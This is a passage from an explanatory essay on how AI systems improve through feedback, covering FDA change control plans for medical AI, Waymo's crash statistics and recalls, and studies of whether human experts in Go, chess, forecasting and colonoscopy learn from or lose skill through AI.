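A law passed in December 2022 created a way round this. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to review along with the product. In its guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks the company to describe the changes it expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version. The company also has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the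 company can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a program finds 92% of the bleeds on brain scans and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that detection doesn't fall and false alarms don't rise. The developer could immediately release a new version that scored 93% and 8%, but not one that scored 96% and 12%, even if some hospitals would prefer it. A version that also detected tumours would need a new application however well it worked, because it would have a new purpose.

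Such a plan shortens the wait for permission, but patients' outcomes still take just as long to arrive. Frequent updates also make testing harder, because if the company tries dozens of versions on the same scans, one may pass by luck. It therefore needs new scans with reliable labels, which have to come from the same slow process that produced its training data.

### When a medical model stays the same

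Leaving a model unchanged has risks too, because patients and medical practice change. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built several models from US veterans' hospital admissions in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models remained about as good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury.

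Suppose a hospital gives extra monitoring to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. If better care reduces every patient's true risk by a third and the model doesn't change, a patient with a predicted risk of 12% now has a true risk of 8%. The model still ranks patients correctly, but the hospital gives extra monitoring to many who no longer need it. Adjusting the model's output to current rates would fix this without any new medical knowledge, so the adjustment is a good candidate for a change control plan.

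Other changes happen too quickly for routine monitoring. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis warning model because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the model was raising false alarms (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

Retraining can introduce new errors if the model has influenced the data. When a warning works, physicians treat the patient early, and the patient may never become seriously ill. The records then show alarming signs followed by a good outcome, so the warning looks false. A model retrained on many such records could learn to associate the signs with good outcomes and stop giving the warning. Developers can reduce this risk by including the treatment in the training data, but ideally they would also know how patients would have fared without it.

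### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs essentially the same driving software in all of its cars. In September 2026, it published a comparison with human drivers covering 271 million miles driven without one. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo found that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. An 82% reduction of that size implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the difference was even greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

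The human figure is an estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, explained the method in a 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They divided the number of police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by the distance people drive there, and adjusted for the types of road and neighbourhood that Waymo's cars use. They also added an allowance for injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government, so the comparison would be unfair to Waymo without this allowance, but the size of the allowance is uncertain. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the 82% reduction could be much smaller if Waymo were compared with a careful, sober professional.

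An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo, by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and people would have had about 203. Even if luck had made Waymo's count a quarter too low, its rate would still be about 60% below the human one. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

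Waymo's figures look more like a fixed lead than the growing one that might be expected from a fleet that pools its experience. An earlier comparison by Kusano's team found a reduction of at least 80% over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far. If its crash rate had followed the learning curve with b = 0.3, an 80% reduction would have grown to about 93%.

The result may be flat for several reasons. Waymo has expanded to new cities and to freeways, which has made the task harder. The latest figure averages all the miles since the start, which hides some recent improvement. The count also includes crashes that other people cause, such as by rear-ending a stopped Waymo, so better driving by Waymo could not prevent all of them.

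### One fault, many cars

Cars that run the same software share its faults, as Waymo's freeway problems show. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Human drivers miss signs too, but seven of them rarely make the same unusual mistake in one area on one day.

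In its filing, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company decided on a recall on 8 June. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a formal notice of a safety defect and a software update, without a trip to a garage. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the start of the update to 16 June and puts the number of vehicles at 3,871.

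*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, after the update, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision or injury, but California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all its markets.

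Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice more in November. One recall was for cars that stopped when a police officer signalled but might not stay stopped, which Waymo had fixed in an update before it filed the recall. The other was for the closed lanes, for which Waymo still had no software remedy by 30 November and was relying on keeping its cars off freeways.

### How long a fix takes

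Waymo's recall filings give dates for some of these loops. The school bus entry comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* and the flood entry from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

| Fault | First event in the account | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a stopped school bus | 22 September 2025 | New software, 5 November 2025 | 44 |
| Entering construction zones | 11 April 2026 | New software, from 16 June 2026 | 66 |
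| Driving into a flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Limits on operation, 20 April 2026 | 0 |

The flood case suggests that Waymo can change how its fleet operates within a day, so sending out new software should account for little of the 44 and 66 days. Most of the time probably went on noticing the pattern, finding the cause, and building and testing a fix. Faster computers could shorten some of these steps, especially if Waymo can train the software in simulation. But the October incidents show the danger of treating a fix as finished before the cars have used it at enough real roadworks.

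The recall for the school bus fault covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the one of 5 November, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault into cars that had handled school buses better before. Waymo identified the first event through its monitoring 33 days after the August release. A fleet that updated more often would get fixes sooner, but it would also have more chances to spread a new fault to every car.

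What Waymo did in November would be much harder to do with human drivers. A driver who enters a construction zone by mistake may learn from it the same evening, but other drivers don't, and no authority can instantly stop everyone with the same weakness from using freeways. Waymo's shared software caused the repeated incidents, but it also let the company remove the risk from all its cars at once, although customers lost a service they wanted.

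The table sets the three fields side by side.

| | Mathematics | Medicine | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop time | Minutes to check a proof in Lean, plus the work of translating it | Hours for written cases; years for outcomes such as missed cancers | Same day for a restriction; about six to nine weeks for two software fixes |
| Quality of feedback | Nearly perfect on whether a proof is valid; people still judge whether the statement is right and the result new | Often late, incomplete or disputed, and treatment can hide whether a warning was right | Clear for crashes, but serious ones are rare; near misses need interpretation |
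| Limits on updating | No regulator; training time and computing power | FDA authorisation, with some changes allowed under an agreed plan | Safety testing, recalls, and state limits on where the cars may drive |
| Standing against people | Far ahead of the historical rate at which mathematicians solved famous problems | Ahead of physicians on many written cases; in real care, the best evidence is for clinicians working with AI | Fewer injury crashes than average drivers; worse at some things most drivers manage, such as avoiding closed lanes |

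## How human experts learn from AI systems

Human experts can study an AI system that outperforms them, so the size of its lead depends on how fast they learn as well as how fast it improves. Suppose the system starts 100 points ahead and gains 10 points a year, while experts close 20% of the gap each year by studying it. The gap falls to 90 points after one year and 66 after five, and eventually settles at 50. By then the experts are gaining 10 points a year, so they keep pace without catching up. If the system gained 20 points a year, the gap would stay at 100, and if its yearly gains kept growing, so would the gap. Experts who let the system do their work could also become less able to do it themselves.

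### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

After losing to AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol said the program had made him realise "that I must study Go more". By the end of 2017, developers had released other programs that played better than any human.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the superhuman Go program KataGo chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so chances of 52% and 49% gave a score of 97.

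The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman AI arrived. A typical move then lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if these improvements simply add up, they total about 18 percentage points.

Players also became more inventive. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before. These moves came earlier in the game after AI arrived, even though new sequences get harder to find as records accumulate. The new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but they improved more, and the difference shrank to about 0.1.

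Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time 99% of games had left all known sequences. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, likewise suggests that people make better decisions when they can observe an AI system's reasoning.

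Professional Go players improved suddenly after AlphaGo, following many years of little change. AI very likely caused the improvement, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess, and teach them to people. They looked for patterns in the neural network's internal activity that corresponded to particular plans, and kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained something missing from human games.

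Four grandmasters each solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
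| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, before bringing it to that square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in earlier puzzles based on this idea, but then found two out of four in new ones. The training didn't seem to help with another idea, valuing space over material. One grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

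All four grandmasters improved, but one did so by only a single puzzle. The experiment had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the experiment didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. It is better evidence that people can understand some of AlphaZero's ideas than that learning them makes a top player stronger.

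### Forecasting with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate at the end of the year (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some could consult a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow superforecasters' methods. Others had a version instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a much weaker model that gave no forecasts.

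Both GPT-4 groups had smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the biased one. When one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network was excluded, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

Surprisingly, the biased assistant still helped. When the researchers asked it directly how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, its answer was almost six times the true number. People may have benefited from discussing the question, or from having any rough figure to start from. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the trial doesn't isolate the reason.

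At the time, people could benefit from an assistant that forecast no better than they did. An earlier version of GPT-4 had done worse than the typical forecast of a human crowd. AI systems now score about as well as top forecasters, so researchers also have to compare people working with AI to AI working alone.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) made this comparison in a small pilot study of students and other adults in Berkeley. Participants forecast answers to Polymarket questions, and some could use one of four AI models. Ming later grouped the participants with AI by how they had used it.

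| Forecaster | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Person who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Person who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Person who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136 (lower is better), only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had always answered 50%, perhaps because it made them more confident in a wrong answer. The nine who reasoned with the AI did slightly better than the best models, which scored 0.046. But these nine were also more curious, more open to being wrong and scored higher on reasoning tests than the others. Ming didn't assign people to a way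 of working, so the difference may come from their traits rather than how they used AI.

Adding human judgment can also make a good AI forecast worse. In a tournament to predict which technology ventures would raise the most money, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that combining Gemini's judgments with the best human's lowered the correlation to 0.67. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so the people and the model had no chance to learn from each other.

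*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its AI system was less accurate than prediction markets, but that averaging the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. The system therefore had some information that the traders had missed, or vice versa. Averaging can make use of such differences without anyone becoming a better forecaster.

Ordinary people probably still forecast better with AI than alone, since they can adopt a good AI forecast. There is only weak evidence that they improve on the AI's own forecast, and no evidence that top forecasters do, because none of these studies compared top forecasters using a current AI system with the same system alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the 2023 trial as a reason to think that the human ceiling "is itself moving", because professional forecasters use language models too. That is plausible, but the trial's participants were recruited from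 an online research site and had more to gain from help than professional forecasters do.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 Polish study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors who got used to this help became worse at finding adenomas without it.

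The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for other factors did not remove the decline.

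Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in detection, but doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may have varied with the season, or it may already have been falling. A comparison with similar centres that hadn't introduced AI would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

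| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but largely because the doctors who did most of the later examinations had found more growths all along. Allowing for differences between the doctors removed nearly all of the gain. Neither group showed a significant lasting gain or loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

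The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors go back to working without AI. If so, a hospital could protect its doctors' skills by having them regularly work without AI for a period, though neither study tested this. AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

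### Students who lost their AI help

Experiments with students and other learners provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, although their subjects aren't experts. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two versions of GPT-4 in high school mathematics classes, with nearly a thousand students according to a summary of the experiment, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. After losing access to an ordinary version, students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. They seem to have used it as a "crutch" during practice. A tutoring version with safeguards for learning largely avoided the harm.

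*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems, then had to solve three more without it. They got 71% of these three right, compared with 77% for people who had no help at any point. The gap was larger in the first experiment, 57% to 74%, but the way the researchers excluded participants probably exaggerated it.

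The loss in the second experiment was concentrated among people who mainly asked for answers. They got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these scores don't establish that hints are harmless. Those who had access and ignored it got 89% right, far above the control group. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though an easy test beforehand had shown no significant difference.

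These experiments measure what people learned or how hard they tried over a short period, so they can't show whether a surgeon with 20 years' practice would lose skill in the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because records of AI use show what people produce with it and not what they can do alone.

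### Why some people learn and others lose skill

Go professionals could study a program's moves, form an idea of why they worked, and then test that idea in games without its help. Students who ask an AI system for an answer skip the attempt and the correction that deliberate practice depends on.

Research on people working with AI supports this explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from a review that had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies gave participants the right answer after a decision. When participants got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the human–AI pair tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback,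 the pair did worse by about the same amount.

An AI's explanation can make bad advice more convincing if people can't find out that the advice is bad. With feedback, they can learn when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. But the positive result comes from only 24 of the 370 measurements, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) adds that it is unclear how far the findings apply to chatbots.

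Designing AI to encourage reasoning has drawbacks. Ming tested a model that asked questions and refused to give answers, and 30% of people reasoned with it, compared with 21% for the ordinary models. But those who would otherwise have adopted an AI's answers did no better than people without AI. Users also rated the model about 1 or 2 out of 10, so a company that sold one like it might lose them to a competitor whose model gave answers.

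### Whether people can keep pace

No study here shows human experts improving as fast as the AI systems they learn from. The Go results come closest, but Shin and colleagues scored every move with the same program, so their results show that professionals got closer to a fixed standard, not that they kept up with newer programs. Within days of starting to train, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee. To test whether people kept pace, researchers would have to score each year's professionals and each year's programs against the same, stronger program.

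AI has improved faster than human experts at forecasting. Bots have almost caught up with Metaculus's professional forecasters. The professionals could learn from language models during that time, but whatever they gained wasn't enough to keep their lead from shrinking.

People have a better chance of catching up once an AI system stops improving. In the example at the start of this section, a 50-point gap would then shrink to about 5 points in ten years. This assumes that people can learn all of the system's skills, but in chess and Go, part of a program's strength comes from calculating far more positions than people can, however much they study.
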